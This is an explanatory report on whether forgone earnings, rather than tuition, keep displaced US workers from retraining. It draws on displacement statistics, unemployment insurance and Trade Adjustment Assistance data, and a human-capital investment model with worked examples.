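# Is lost income the main barrier to retraining displaced workers?

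## What does losing a job cost, and what help with retraining exists?

A displaced worker is someone who has lost an established job because the employer closed, moved or cut the work. Retraining teaches such people the skills for a different job, through a few weeks in a classroom, a two-year college course, an apprenticeship or paid training with a new employer. The US federal government has paid for retraining on a large scale since the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962, whose sponsors worried about automation. Under that law, 1.9 million people went through training between 1963 and 1972 (Jacobs 2025, *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*). Men mostly learned machine-shop work, car repair and welding, and women learned clerical work.

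Training has two costs. The direct cost is tuition, fees, books and equipment. The other, which economists call forgone earnings, is the pay the worker could have earned in a new job during the training, minus anything earned while studying. For a full-time course, forgone earnings can be much larger than the direct cost.

### What displaced workers lose

The official US count of displaced workers comes from a survey that the Census Bureau runs every second January. The latest release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), reports that 7.4 million people aged 20 and over lost jobs between January 2023 and December 2025 because their workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or their employer abolished their position. About 3.3 million of them had held the job for at least three years, which the bureau calls long-tenured. That is 746,000 more than in the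 count for 2021 to 2023.

By January 2026, 66.1% of the long-tenured group had work again, 18.3% were looking for it and 15.7% had left the labour force. Workers aged 25 to 54 were more likely to have found a job (72.9%) than those aged 55 to 64 (57.3%). The overall re-employment rate had barely changed in two years.

Among displaced workers who went from one full-time job to another and reported their old pay, about 49% earned as much as before or more, down from about 62% two years earlier. Just over a quarter earned at least 20% less than in the lost job, while a little under a quarter earned at least 20% more.

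These figures probably understate the damage. They leave out everyone who has no job or only a part-time one, and they compare new pay with old pay, not with what the worker would be earning by now had the job lasted. A 1993 study by the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, which is still central to the field, followed a large sample of displaced Pennsylvania workers from the late 1970s and estimated what they would have earned without the layoff. *Policies to Reduce High-Tenured Displaced Workers’ Earnings Losses Through Retraining* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan 2011) reports that the workers earned 25% less than that over ten years. Former factory workers who found a job in another sector earned about 40% less, and even those who stayed in their old industry lost more than 15%.

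The three economists put the typical loss over the rest of a career at about $220,000. That figure is for long-tenured workers who lose their jobs in a recession, a qualifier they leave out of their introduction. Factory workers who lost their jobs in Pennsylvania at that time also faced a bad labour market, so 25% is better read as an estimate for such conditions than as a constant.

Losses also depend on how long the worker had been in the job. Wage records from Washington State, which Jacobson and colleagues cite, give the drop four years after displacement:

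| Years in the lost job | Average earnings loss after four years |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 | 10% |
| 3 to 6 | 23% |
| More than 6 | Over 30% |

One explanation for the lasting losses of long-serving workers is that they build skills only one employer or industry will pay for. A steelworker's knowledge of the open-hearth furnace was worth little once the mills switched to a newer process. Minimum-wage workers, by contrast, lose little in the long run because their next job pays about the same as the last.

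Later research mostly agrees that the losses last. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reviews studies in which the effects persist for more than a decade, and some that find unstable incomes for 15 to 20 years and higher mortality. In one of these studies, older workers lost more than twice as much as younger ones. Findings on education conflict. One US study found that workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20% of their wages and high-school dropouts 3%, whereas a Swedish study found smaller losses among the better educated.

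In their review, displaced workers who moved into jobs that demanded more skill caught up within seven years with the pay they would otherwise have had, while those who moved into less demanding jobs never did. This may not show that retraining works, though policymakers understandably find it encouraging, because people who manage to move up may differ from those who don't in ways that no course could change.

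As a rule of thumb, Jacobson and colleagues suggest that long-tenured workers suffer about 15% of their total earnings loss while unemployed and about 85% after they return to work, through lower pay. Retraining is meant to reduce that later loss, but workers have to pay for it while they have no wage.

### What the public programmes pay for

Four federal or federal–state programmes matter most here, and they cover quite different things.

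| Programme | Tuition | Living costs | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance (UI) | No | Part of the old wage, for a limited time | People who lost a job through no fault of their own and had earned enough beforehand |
| Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) | Yes, for those who get a voucher | Very little | Job seekers, with separate funds for low-income adults and for displaced workers |
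| Pell grants | Yes | Only what is left after tuition | Undergraduates from lower-income households |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) | Yes | Yes, through a weekly allowance after UI runs out | Workers who lost jobs to foreign trade |

Unemployment insurance (UI) is the first program most displaced workers encounter. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* describes its aims as temporarily replacing part of workers' wages and supporting the economy in recessions. These aims do not include paying for study. Claimants must normally look for work and take a suitable job if one comes up, although states waive this for people in state-approved training.

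Unemployment benefits are modest. In the year to July 2026, the average benefit was $492.33 a week and the average claim lasted 15.88 weeks, according to the Department of Labor, and about 36% of claimants used up their entitlement. Multiplying the two averages gives roughly $7,800 for a typical claim. States set their own maximum weekly benefits, which range from $235 in Mississippi to $1,152 in Washington, according to the National Employment Law Project. Claimants can usually receive benefits for up to 26 weeks, but Fortune reports that Arkansas, Florida and North Carolina have cut the limit to 12.

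Estimates of how much of the old wage unemployment benefits replace vary. The National Academy of Social Insurance (2023) divided each claimant's benefit by that claimant's earlier wage and got an average of about 43% for 2022. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on low- and middle-income workers, puts the average below 40%. State averages from 1996 to 2016 ranged from 42.6% in Louisiana to 67.1% in Hawaii in the St. Louis Fed's *Unemployment Insurance Eligibility, Replacement and Takeup Rates across the U.S* (2026), but those data are old. About 43% seems a fair working figure for the country. It will be too high for well-paid workers, who have the most pay to lose, because state caps limit their benefits most.

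Many unemployed people get no unemployment benefits. In the same St. Louis Fed data, the share of unemployed people who qualified ranged from 30.5% in Alaska to 70.3% in New Hampshire. In the ten states where eligible people were least likely to claim, no more than about 60% of them did. Someone with three or more years of steady pay should be more likely to qualify than these averages imply, because eligibility depends largely on past earnings.

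WIOA, the 2014 law that replaced the Workforce Investment Act (WIA) of 1998, works through local job centres. The centres mostly help people find jobs, through advice, information about vacancies and counselling, and many participants never go on to training. According to Jacobs in *AI & the Retraining Challenge*, about 500,000 people a year take part in the law's adult and displaced-worker streams, and about 200,000 of them, or two in five, receive a training voucher, at a total cost of about $500 million, or $2,500 each. By comparison, the federal government spends some $25 billion a year on Pell grants.

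The Bureau of Labor Statistics' total for 2023 to 2025 works out at about 2.5 million displaced workers a year. Even if every WIOA voucher went to one of them, which is far from the case, the vouchers would reach only about one in twelve. The programme also does little to combine wages with training. Paid on-the-job training made up less than 10% of WIOA training in 2023–24, and apprenticeships 2%.

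Pell grants can support a longer course, and students may spend what remains after tuition on rent and food. But Congress designed them mainly for undergraduates from poorer families. Jacobson and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that many long-tenured workers stopped qualifying once a new job raised their family income too high, and that others didn't qualify because they already had a degree. They also considered the grants too small for adults with children and a mortgage.

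TAA is the exception in the table because it paid for training and also gave workers an income while they trained. Workers could receive its weekly Trade Readjustment Allowance (TRA) after their UI ended, normally only if they were in training. TAA's authority to accept new groups of workers lapsed in July 2022. Even before then, it was not meant for workers who lost their jobs to software rather than foreign competition.

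For most displaced workers, the money for living costs runs out well before they could finish enough training to recover their earnings. Jacobson and colleagues estimate that it takes about two academic years of study to make up a 20% loss of earnings. Twenty-six weeks of UI cover less than half of that time, and twelve weeks cover only a small part. Jacobson and colleagues also estimated that the training vouchers of the time were worth about a tenth of what a long-tenured worker would need.

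### The claim

These gaps have led people to conclude that lost income, rather than the price of the course, limits how many displaced workers retrain. A worker who used to earn $1,000 a week and could now get a job at $800 would give up $41,600 in wages during a year of full-time study. UI at 43% of the old wage would replace $11,180 over 26 weeks, leaving a loss of about $30,000 before tuition. If the worker would otherwise have spent the first six months looking for a job, the loss falls to $20,800, since the UI would have come either way. Both losses are many times the average WIOA voucher.

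Julian Jacobs, an Oxford doctoral student who also works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, makes a version of this argument in a May 2025 commentary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He writes that workers who retrain give up time and bear "the opportunity cost of forgoing labor income", meaning the pay they could have earned instead. He adds that for families without savings, even a government payment for taking part may not be enough.

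Forgone pay is only one of his concerns. He also doubts that there will be enough good jobs to retrain for, notes that workers near retirement may not want to start again, and thinks training providers are bad at predicting which skills employers will want. In the longer essay he adds transport, child care and a confusing choice of courses. His main complaint is that the training has done little for the people who took it. When he talks about savings, he means families who still have jobs and would have to leave them to retrain. A displaced worker has already lost the old wage and gives up only the wage from the next job, which may be lower and may be months away. The argument about forgone pay is weaker for that worker, but it still applies.

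Jacobson and colleagues argue that long-tenured workers can't pay for training out of their own pockets, because UI replaced only about 47% of earnings when they wrote and new jobs often paid 80% or less of the old wage. In their view, low income and tuition are parts of one problem, a shortage of cash. Economists call this a liquidity constraint, a lack of savings or credit to live on during training even when the training would pay off. They name a lack of information as the other main obstacle. Their remedy includes incentives to hold a full-time job while studying, so that workers give up less in earnings.

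In October 2026 four Democratic senators, led by Ron Wyden of Oregon, introduced the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment insurance by 2028. A separate title, "Transition wages for retraining", contains a wage programme and a pilot scholarship. The sponsors present the bill as preparation for job losses from AI, though Blake (2026) notes in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that such losses are not yet widespread.

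Others would start with unemployment insurance. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, also from October, calls for higher benefits that last longer and raises concerns about a separate program for AI alone. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* argues that a system built to insure wages is not equipped to handle large shifts between kinds of work.

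The case for these proposals requires only that lost income be a barrier to retraining, not the main one, or simply that people without work need money. Jacobs does not make the stronger claim that lost income is the binding constraint, meaning that removing it would raise retraining more than removing any other obstacle.

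## When is lost income the main barrier to retraining, and how could one tell?

Economists treat retraining as an investment: a person gives up money now in the hope of higher pay later. Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, worked out the theory, building on earlier work by Theodore Schultz and others. He defined the gain from training as the present value of the extra earnings minus the cost. Present value is what a future sum is worth today, given the interest that money in hand could earn. Applied to a displaced worker, the rule is to train if

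B/(1 + i) + B/(1 + i)² + … + B/(1 + i)ᴺ > D + F + M

The symbols stand for the following:

- B is the yearly gain in pay that the worker expects from the training, including any better chance of having a job at all.
- N is the number of years the gain lasts.
- i is the yearly interest rate.
- D is the direct cost.
- F is forgone earnings.
- M is the non-money cost of study, such as strain on the family or dread of the classroom, put into dollars.

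The income a displaced worker loses by retraining for a year is F = p × W − E, where W is the yearly pay in the job they would otherwise take, p is the share of the year they would have spent in that job, and E is anything they earn while studying. The old wage is left out because the worker has already lost it.

How long the gain lasts matters as much as its size. Ben-Porath (1967), in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*, gave a formula for the value, at age t, of one more unit of skill:

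a/(r + δ) × [1 − e^(−(r + δ)(T − t))]

In this formula, a is what employers pay each year for a unit of skill, r is the interest rate, δ is the rate at which skills lose their value, and T is the retirement age. The value of a skill shrinks as retirement approaches and reaches zero at retirement, which is the textbook explanation for why older workers train less. Because r and δ appear only as a sum, a faster loss of skill value makes training less attractive by the same amount as an equal rise in the interest rate.

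### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A worker loses a job that paid $52,500 and can expect the next one to pay $42,000. Without training, the worker would be employed for 60% of the coming year, so a year of full-time study costs 0.6 × $42,000 = $25,200 in forgone earnings. Tuition and books add $5,000, for a total of $30,200. The example assumes for now that the non-money cost is zero.

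At 4% interest, with the first gain arriving a year after the cost, the worker breaks even if training raises pay by about $2,220 a year for 20 years, roughly 5% more than the $42,000 job pays. If the gain lasts only five years, it has to be about $6,780 a year, or roughly 16%.

Anyone who used the old wage by mistake would put the cost at $57,500, nearly twice the right figure. The chance of finding work matters almost as much:

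| Share of the year the worker would be employed | Forgone earnings | Total cost | Break-even raise over 20 years | Break-even raise over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $42,000 | $47,000 | $3,460 | $10,560 |
| 60% | $25,200 | $30,200 | $2,220 | $6,780 |
| 30% | $12,600 | $17,600 | $1,300 | $3,950 |

The 60% figure holds only if the worker doesn't have to start the job search from scratch after the course. If training only postpones a five-month search, the worker loses a full year of work and the top row applies. Which row applies probably depends on whether trainees can look for work during the last months of the course, or whether the college has employers ready to hire them.

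The break-even raise is also higher if workers require a higher return or if the gain from training fades. Becker argued that an informed person would want more than the safe rate of interest, because the returns to training are uncertain and nobody can sell a skill or use it as collateral. At 10% instead of 4%, the break-even raise is about $3,550 a year over 20 years. At 4% interest, if the gain shrinks by a tenth every year, the raise has to start at about $4,480.

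Age matters much less in the five-year case. Becker pointed out that youth is hardly an advantage if an investment pays off for only a couple of years, since almost everyone has that many working years left. A 30-year-old and a 55-year-old would face the same $6,780 hurdle.

### How the example compares with real prices and pay

The example's invented tuition is close to the real price. *Trends in College Pricing and Student Aid 2026* (Ma, Warner and Edwards, 2026) puts average published tuition and fees at public two-year colleges at $4,210 for 2026–27, ranging from $1,440 in California to $8,950 in Vermont. That average leaves about $800 of the example's $5,000 for books and equipment.

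Many students pay less. Ma and colleagues report that, on average, grants have covered tuition and fees for first-time full-time students at these colleges since 2009–10. A displaced worker may not be a first-time student, though, or may earn too much to get the same grants.

The hypothetical wage of $808 a week is on the low side. Full-time workers aged 25 and over who finished high school and did not go to college had median pay of $994 a week in the second quarter of 2026, and a quarter of them earned less than $744, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quartiles and selected deciles of usual weekly earnings by educational attainment* (2026). The median for all full-time workers was $1,232 a week, or about $64,000 a year, in the third quarter, according to the Bureau's *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026).

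The employment share is harder to check. The re-employment rate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics displacement survey includes people who lost their jobs three years earlier, so the share employed in the first year after a layoff is probably lower.

An older, more detailed calculation by Jacobson and colleagues gives a similar split. They estimated the cost of two years of study for a 40-year-old who could have taken a $36,000 job after six months. Tuition, books and fees came to $7,692 and transport to $2,982. Lost after-tax pay came to $40,500 and lost job benefits, such as health insurance, to $22,458. Lost pay and benefits were therefore about 86% of the $73,632 total. For a worker with children, the researchers added $20,000 for child care, which looks too high, since many parents would also have needed child care if they had taken the job.

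Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, estimated that workers who took up TAA gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training, far less than the figure in the example. He compared similar laid-off workers whose applications went to lenient or strict government investigators. Some of those who trained presumably had poor prospects of finding other work (a low p).

### Why a large share of the cost proves little

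In the invented example, forgone earnings are 83% of the cost. It is tempting to conclude that they must be what stops people. But the rule compares the total cost with the gain, and a dollar off one part of the cost does exactly as much as a dollar off another. What matters is how many workers would change their minds if a given cost went away, which depends on the raises they expect:

| Raise the worker expects, each year for 20 years | What would bring the worker into training |
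|---|---|
| Under $370 | Neither free tuition nor full replacement of forgone earnings is enough alone |
| $370 to $1,850 | Full replacement of forgone earnings, but not free tuition |
| $1,850 to $2,220 | Either one |
| Over $2,220 | Nothing further: training already pays |

If most displaced workers are in the second row, lost income is the main barrier. If most are in the first, paying them to study will mostly fail, even though lost income is still 83% of the cost. If most are in the last row and still don't enrol, the barrier is something the simple rule leaves out, such as a lack of cash. Adding a non-money cost of $10,000 would raise every threshold by about $740.

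In a comparison like this, replacing lost income in full will usually look more effective than free tuition because it gives the worker five times as much money. That difference makes it likely, before anyone collects data, that full income replacement would bring in more people. The claim that a dollar of income support brings in more people than a dollar off tuition needs a separate test, and it does not hold in this model.

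A high wage also doesn't necessarily make lost income a high barrier. Ben-Porath showed that if people build skill using only their own time, a general rise in the pay for skill doesn't change how much they train, because the cost of an hour of study and the value of the skill it produces rise together. This nearly holds in the example, where a worker whose next job paid the national median of about $64,000 would give up $38,400 instead of $25,200 but would still need a raise of about 5% to break even over 20 years.

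### Price, cash and return

Three problems can keep a worker out of training. Training may cost too much because the worker would give up a good wage. The worker may have no cash to live on during training, even if it would be worthwhile in the long run. Or the return may be too low or uncertain to justify even a modest cost. People often describe all three as "workers can't afford to retrain", but the remedies differ. A loan gives the worker cash to live on but doesn't reduce the wages lost. A better course can improve a poor return, which neither a loan nor a grant can do.

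Workers in Ben-Porath's model never run short of cash, because he assumed that people can borrow as much as they like at a constant interest rate. They choose the training that maximizes their lifetime income and decide afterwards when to spend the money. A worker with no savings therefore trains as much as an otherwise identical worker with plenty. The borrowing assumption is false for someone who has just lost a job and has a mortgage to pay. The model is useful mainly because it shows that forgone earnings can discourage training even among people who have no trouble paying their bills.

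Becker allowed for trouble with borrowing. He argued that forgone pay is as hard to bear as tuition, though some people had claimed it is easier because it only means doing without, not finding the money. Someone who could earn $1,000 and whose training costs $800 has $200 left to live on, whether the $800 is lost pay or a school bill. The displaced worker in the invented example is worse off. Potential earnings are $25,200 and the cost is $30,200, so the worker is $5,000 short before buying any food.

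The cash a student needs also differs from the price of the course. Ma and colleagues put the average yearly budget for a full-time student at a public two-year college at $22,000, including tuition, housing, food, transport and personal spending. Adding that budget to forgone earnings would count living costs twice, since the worker has to eat and pay rent in either case. But the budget is a fair first estimate of the cash the worker needs. Suppose the worker gets UI at 43% of the old wage, which is $434 a week, for 26 weeks. That provides about $11,300, leaving roughly $10,700 to come from savings, a spouse or a lender. A family with a mortgage would need more.

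The risk that a course won't lead to a better job lowers its expected return. A worker who thinks the chance of success is 50% needs a raise twice as large as if success were certain, about $4,440 a year in the 20-year case.

### Who receives the support matters

Depending on its rules, an income scheme may lower the cost of training or only give the worker more cash. In the TAA programme that Hyman studied, workers received on average about $15,000 a year in extended benefits while they trained. If the hypothetical worker could get $15,000 only by enrolling, the cost of the year would fall from $30,200 to $15,200, and the break-even raise over 20 years would halve to about $1,120. The worker would also have more cash. Because support for trainees alone both lowers the cost and provides cash, one cannot tell from a rise in enrolment after such a scheme begins whether cost or lack of cash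 was holding people back.

A lump sum that workers keep whether or not they train, such as severance pay, leaves the cost of training at $30,200. If a lump sum leads more people to train, the most likely reason is that they had been short of cash.

Ordinary UI is in between, but closer to the lump sum. Payments stop when a claimant takes a job, but not during approved training. The hypothetical worker would draw benefits for about 21 weeks while looking for work and for the full 26 weeks while training, so enrolling adds five weeks of benefits, or about $2,260. The worker would receive the other $9,000 or so either way. In a state with a 12-week limit, the worker would use up all 12 weeks either way, so UI would not lower the cost of training.

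This changes if benefits last much longer. With a full year of UI, the worker would draw about $13,500 more as a trainee than as a job seeker, which is nearly as strong an incentive as $15,000 paid only to trainees. Long extensions of UI, which are common in recessions, can therefore act partly as a subsidy for study.

Jacobson and colleagues observe that displaced workers often quit training after about six months, when UI usually runs out, and attribute this to families running short of money. That is plausible, but the income a trainee gives up by staying also rises when benefits end. A trainee who turns down an $808-a-week job gives up only $374 a week while benefits last, and the full $808 afterward. Someone with ample savings might leave at that point too, so the timing is harder to interpret as a sign that families ran short of money.

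### Four tests

Nobody can observe the raise a worker expects or how much that worker dislikes school, so the evidence has to come from how workers respond when one part of the calculation changes. The table lists the responses to expect if each of the three problems were the main barrier.

| What changes | If the price is the main problem | If cash is the main problem | If the return is the main problem |
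|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs become scarce for a time | More workers enrol | Few more enrol, or fewer | Little change |
| Tuition falls | A modest rise, in line with the saving | A rise where students must pay up front | Little change |
| Trainees alone receive an income | More enrol | More enrol | Few enrol, unless the payment itself attracts them |
| Every displaced worker receives a lump sum | Little change | More enrol | Little change |
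| Trainees receive both tuition and an income | Most eligible workers enrol | Most eligible workers enrol | Many still stay out |

One test is whether enrolment rises during a temporary slump. A slump is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on forgone earnings because it lowers p but leaves the value of a skill after the recovery roughly unchanged. In the invented example, a fall in p from 60% to 30% cuts the cost of training by $12,600, more than twice as much as free tuition would.

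Slumps also drain savings, which would push enrolment down, and governments often extend unemployment insurance in the same months. Because more people lose their jobs, total enrolment can rise even if each displaced worker is no more likely to train, so the useful figure is enrolment per displaced worker. If the lost jobs never come back, the return to local training may fall along with the income workers give up to train.

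**Does enrolment rise when tuition falls?** If it rises strongly, direct cost matters more than its small share of the total suggests. Tuition cuts and stipends should be compared per dollar, because $1,000 off tuition and a $1,000 stipend are equivalent under Becker's rule. If people respond much more to one than to the other, something outside the rule is affecting their choice, perhaps the need to pay fees before the term begins or the appeal of the word "free". A weak response is little evidence that tuition doesn't matter if grants already covered the students' fees, because the cut didn't change what they paid.

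The most direct test is whether enrolment rises when someone replaces the lost income. But some of the people who enrol would have trained without help, so the money spent on them is deadweight, and others may enrol for the payments. Jacobson and colleagues argue that TAA, by tying extended benefits to training, encouraged some workers to enter low-return courses to keep their payments. A rise in enrolment can therefore show that income support changes behaviour, but later earnings are needed to judge whether the training was worth it.

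When a programme covers both tuition and lost income, the number of people who still don't enrol sets a rough upper limit on how much lost income can explain. Their reasons may include doubts about the return, a long journey to the college, or never having heard of the programme. Low enrolment alone doesn't show which of these reasons applies. In Washington State in the early 1990s, only about 15% of the long-tenured displaced workers whom Jacobson and colleagues studied enrolled at a community college around the time they lost their jobs. The researchers could not tell whether the rest lacked information, confidence or money.

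What a worker's decision not to retrain shows also depends on how much of the lost income the programme replaces. TAA paid $15,000 a year, more than the roughly $10,000 in income that Hyman's average trainee gave up, and it also covered tuition. For workers like those, it removed most of the financial barrier. A worker who could easily have found a $42,000 job would still have lost far more than TAA paid, so that worker's decision to stay out is not evidence against lost income being the main barrier.

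## Did workers train when Trade Adjustment Assistance paid their living costs?

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is the closest the United States has come to removing both costs of retraining at once, because it offers free courses and a weekly Trade Readjustment Allowance (TRA). In the mid-2000s, the period researchers have studied most closely, about half of eligible workers took up any substantial benefit, and only about a quarter took a course that TAA paid for. If money were the only barrier to retraining, nearly all of them should have enrolled.

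This evidence against lost income being the main barrier is weaker than it seems, because more than half of the workers who stayed out did not know about TRA, and TRA typically replaced only about half of a worker's old pay.

### How the income came to depend on training

TAA began as income support with training as an extra. Under the 1962 law, workers could receive up to 75% of their old wage for a year, including unemployment insurance, and for 26 more weeks if they took a free training course. But Leibenluft (2026) reports in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* that the government approved none of the 26 applications filed in the first six years.

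The Trade Act of 1974 loosened the program's rules and raised its payments. By 1981 the government had certified 1.3 million workers as laid off because of trade, and they did not have to train to receive the payments. After nearly 700,000 workers were certified in 1980 alone, Congress cut the payments to the level of state unemployment insurance in 1981. In 1988 it made training a condition of payment.

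| Year of law | Longest income support, counting UI | Link to training |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 52 weeks, or 78 in training | None for the first year |
| 1981 | 52 weeks, or 78 in training | None for the first year |
| 1988 | 52 weeks, or 78 in training | Train or get a waiver |
| 2002 | 104 weeks, or 130 with remedial courses | Enrol within 8 weeks of certification or 16 weeks of the layoff, whichever is later, or get a waiver |
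| 2009 | 130 weeks, or 156 with remedial courses | Enrol within 26 weeks of certification or layoff, whichever is later, or get a waiver |

The waivers make TAA harder to interpret as a test of income support, because they let some workers receive it without enrolling in training.

In 2002, Congress set tight deadlines to hurry workers into courses. *Characteristics of Trainees and Training Programs* (Berk 2012) lists six reasons states could waive the deadline for a worker: the old employer was likely to call the worker back, the worker already had marketable skills, retirement was less than two years away, the worker was in poor health, no suitable course existed, or the course started too late. States used waivers freely, partly because workers who missed the deadline could lose a tax credit that covered 65% of their health insurance premiums. According to *The Evaluation of the Trade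 Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet 2012), the waivers almost entirely cancelled the effect of the deadlines.

However, a waiver covered only basic TRA, which usually lasted 26 weeks after UI ended. The further year of payments under the 2002 law went only to workers in training, so a worker who expected to be out of work for more than a year still had a financial reason to enrol.

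In 2009 Congress opened TAA to service and public-sector workers, relaxed the deadline and allowed part-time courses, though part-time students could not receive TRA. Those rules expired in February 2011. A law passed that October restored most of them but restricted waivers and abolished the one for workers close to retirement.

The programme has accepted no new groups of workers since July 2022, and the U.S. Department of Labor's notice saying so was still in force in September 2026. Workers whom the department had certified may still qualify if they lost their jobs by 30 June 2022. Congress has kept funding their benefits (Congressional Research Service, 2025), but the Trump administration has proposed ending the programme.

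A 2025 U.S. Senate bill would restore TAA and deal with petitions from the years since the rules lapsed. A 2026 House bill, H.R. 7805, would reopen the programme to new petitions and repeal the clause that brought back older, narrower rules before it shut down. Neither bill had reopened TAA by September 2026.

### What the money covered

TAA spent about twice as much on living costs as on courses. Hyman reports medians of $15,000 a year in income support and $7,500 a year in training for 2001 to 2016. The U.S. Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Fact Sheet* gives averages of $23,000 in income support and $13,000 in training per worker, nearly the same split.

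Tuition was almost free for workers. Federal rules barred states from approving a course that would cost the worker anything. States capped the price of training, but the caps were generous, such as New York's $15,000 for a plan of up to 130 weeks. *National Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (Dolfin and Berk, 2010) found that workers in TAA-funded courses paid less than 1% of the cost themselves.

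The income was less complete. Participants in Dolfin and Berk's survey had earned an average of $28,250 in the year before they lost their jobs, so $15,000 would replace about 53% of their earnings. This comparison is rough because it mixes a median with an average and covers different years.

TAA looks better when compared with the pay from the next job. Suppose that job paid 80% of the old wage, or $22,600 a year. A worker who would have held it for only 60% of the year gives up about $13,600 by studying, which TRA would cover. A worker who could start the job tomorrow gives up the full $22,600, and TRA would leave them about $7,600 short.

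Health insurance costs widened the gap. About 93% of eligible workers had held jobs that offered insurance. Under the tax credit, they still had to pay 35% of the premium while living on UI-level payments, and only 14% of participants received the credit. Among participants who knew about it but did not apply, 36% gave expense as the main reason.

The income support could also run out before training ended. Trainees waited an average of 32 weeks between claiming UI and starting a course, then spent about 79 weeks in it. That is 111 weeks in total, but workers not taking remedial classes could get only 104 weeks of support. A worker who added this up in advance would have expected several weeks without income at the end. Many probably did not choose to start so late, since more than half of eligible workers lost their jobs before the government had certified the layoff.

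### How many workers took it up

The Labor Department commissioned the main evaluation in 2004. Researchers chose 26 states at random, containing about 90% of eligible workers, and studied layoffs the department had certified between November 2005 and October 2006. They surveyed 2,860 eligible workers by phone about 28 months after each had claimed unemployment insurance, and called participants again about two years later.

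D'Amico and Schochet report that about 50% of eligible workers received a significant benefit, meaning TRA income support, TAA-funded training, the health insurance credit, a wage supplement for older workers, or a travel or relocation allowance. Roughly 90% of these participants drew TRA, but only about half took TAA-funded training.

The total is somewhat higher if it includes training that the program did not pay for. In Dolfin and Berk's survey, 60% of participants and 14% of non-participants started a course within a year of becoming eligible, whoever paid for it. That is about 37% of all eligible workers, so more than six in ten did not train in the first year, even though tuition was free and an income was available.

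Take-up varied by state, from 30% or less of eligible workers in some to more than 80% in others. Dolfin and Berk found that local economic conditions and states' experience with the programme explained little of this variation. Participation was higher where more workers remembered a visit or briefing from the state's layoff-response staff. The researchers also suspected that some states had incomplete lists of affected workers. Such wide variation under the same federal rules suggests that how states ran the programme mattered a good deal, though differences among the workers must account for some of it.

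The 50% figure probably overstates take-up among everyone the programme was meant for, because the sample included only people who had drawn at least one UI payment and so left out anyone who went straight into a new job. Hyman cites a lower range, 25% to 45%, from another report on the same evaluation. The difference may be due to how eligibility and take-up were defined. For instance, 25% would match the share who took a TAA-funded course.

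Two other sources support the lower end of the range. Leibenluft reports that about 130,000 workers a year were covered between 2004 and 2006 and that fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2006), by GAO, the agency that audits federal programmes for Congress, covers five factory closures that affected about 1,500 workers. The share who entered training ranged from 9% to 39%. It was highest at a circuit-board plant in Massachusetts and no more than a third at the other four sites. At a paper mill in Washington State, more than half the workers were 55 or older. Only 5% of that older group trained, and nearly 60% retired.

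Take-up was also lower among better-paid workers and college graduates. Some 41% of eligible workers who had earned more than $19.90 an hour took part, compared with 56% of those who had earned between $9.91 and $12.90. The rate for college graduates was 36%. Forgone pay may have discouraged these groups from training, especially as state caps on UI also limited TRA for the better paid. But they may simply have needed retraining less.

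D'Amico and Schochet compared TAA participants with UI claimants from the same areas who had similar work histories but were not eligible for TAA. Over about four years, 66% of participants got some education or training, compared with 27% of the matched workers, and the average participant spent about eight times as many weeks in it. Eligible workers who did not take part trained no more than their own matched group. Since half of eligible workers took part, the difference of 39 percentage points works out at about 20 extra trainees for every 100 eligible workers.

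Even 20 is probably an overestimate. Participants chose to join, and 65% of them said they had applied because they wanted training. The researchers could match workers on age, pay and years in the job, but not on how much they wanted to go back to school. TAA also supplied tuition and income together, so the comparison can't show how many of the extra trainees came for the income. It suggests that the package drew in some people who would not otherwise have studied, but did not change what most eligible workers did.

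### The reasons workers gave

Dolfin and Berk asked 334 workers why they had never applied for TAA, and asked everyone who had not trained why they hadn't. Berk's later report gives the answers of 673 participants who did not train. Workers could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Why they never applied | Why they did not train (non-participants) | Why they did not train (participants) |
|---|---|---|---|
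| Found a job | 36% | 42% | 20% |
| Not interested in training | 10% | 29% | 45% |
| Lacked information or thought they were ineligible | 38% | 7% | 5% |
| No suitable training | Not listed | 11% | 13% |
| Cost or other financial reasons | Not listed | 8% | 7% |

Only about one worker in 13 blamed money (bottom row), but these workers already had an offer of free tuition and an income with it, so the answers don't rule out money as the main barrier without TAA. For participants, the 7% measures the shortage that remained after TAA had paid, and has little bearing on how many would have been short of money without it. The bottom row also leaves out workers who could not live on UI-level payments and took the first job they found. They would appear in the top row.

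Of the reasons workers gave, finding a job points most clearly to forgone earnings. Among those who never applied, 36% gave it as at least part of the reason, as did 20% of participants who did not train. Not all of them would necessarily have trained if someone had fully replaced the earnings they would have given up. Some had probably found jobs they liked and had little to gain from training. Others may have started work before the government certified their layoff, when they could not yet get TAA benefits.

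GAO's interviews also suggest that some workers were short of cash. At four of the five closures, up to about a quarter of workers never visited the local job centre, where they could have learned about training. They most often said that they needed a job right away and had no time to go, or that they did not need help. People who need work immediately are unlikely to wait to find out whether a programme might pay for two years of study.

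"Not interested" is harder to classify. A person may have no interest in training because they dislike classrooms, because the course seems unlikely to lead to a job, or because they don't want to go a year without full pay. Age explains part of this lack of interest. Participants who did not train were 52.5 years old on average, compared with 46.1 for those who did, and 27% of those who did not train were over 60, with little time left to benefit from a course. Many of these people were drawing TRA on a waiver, and some had no plan to work again.

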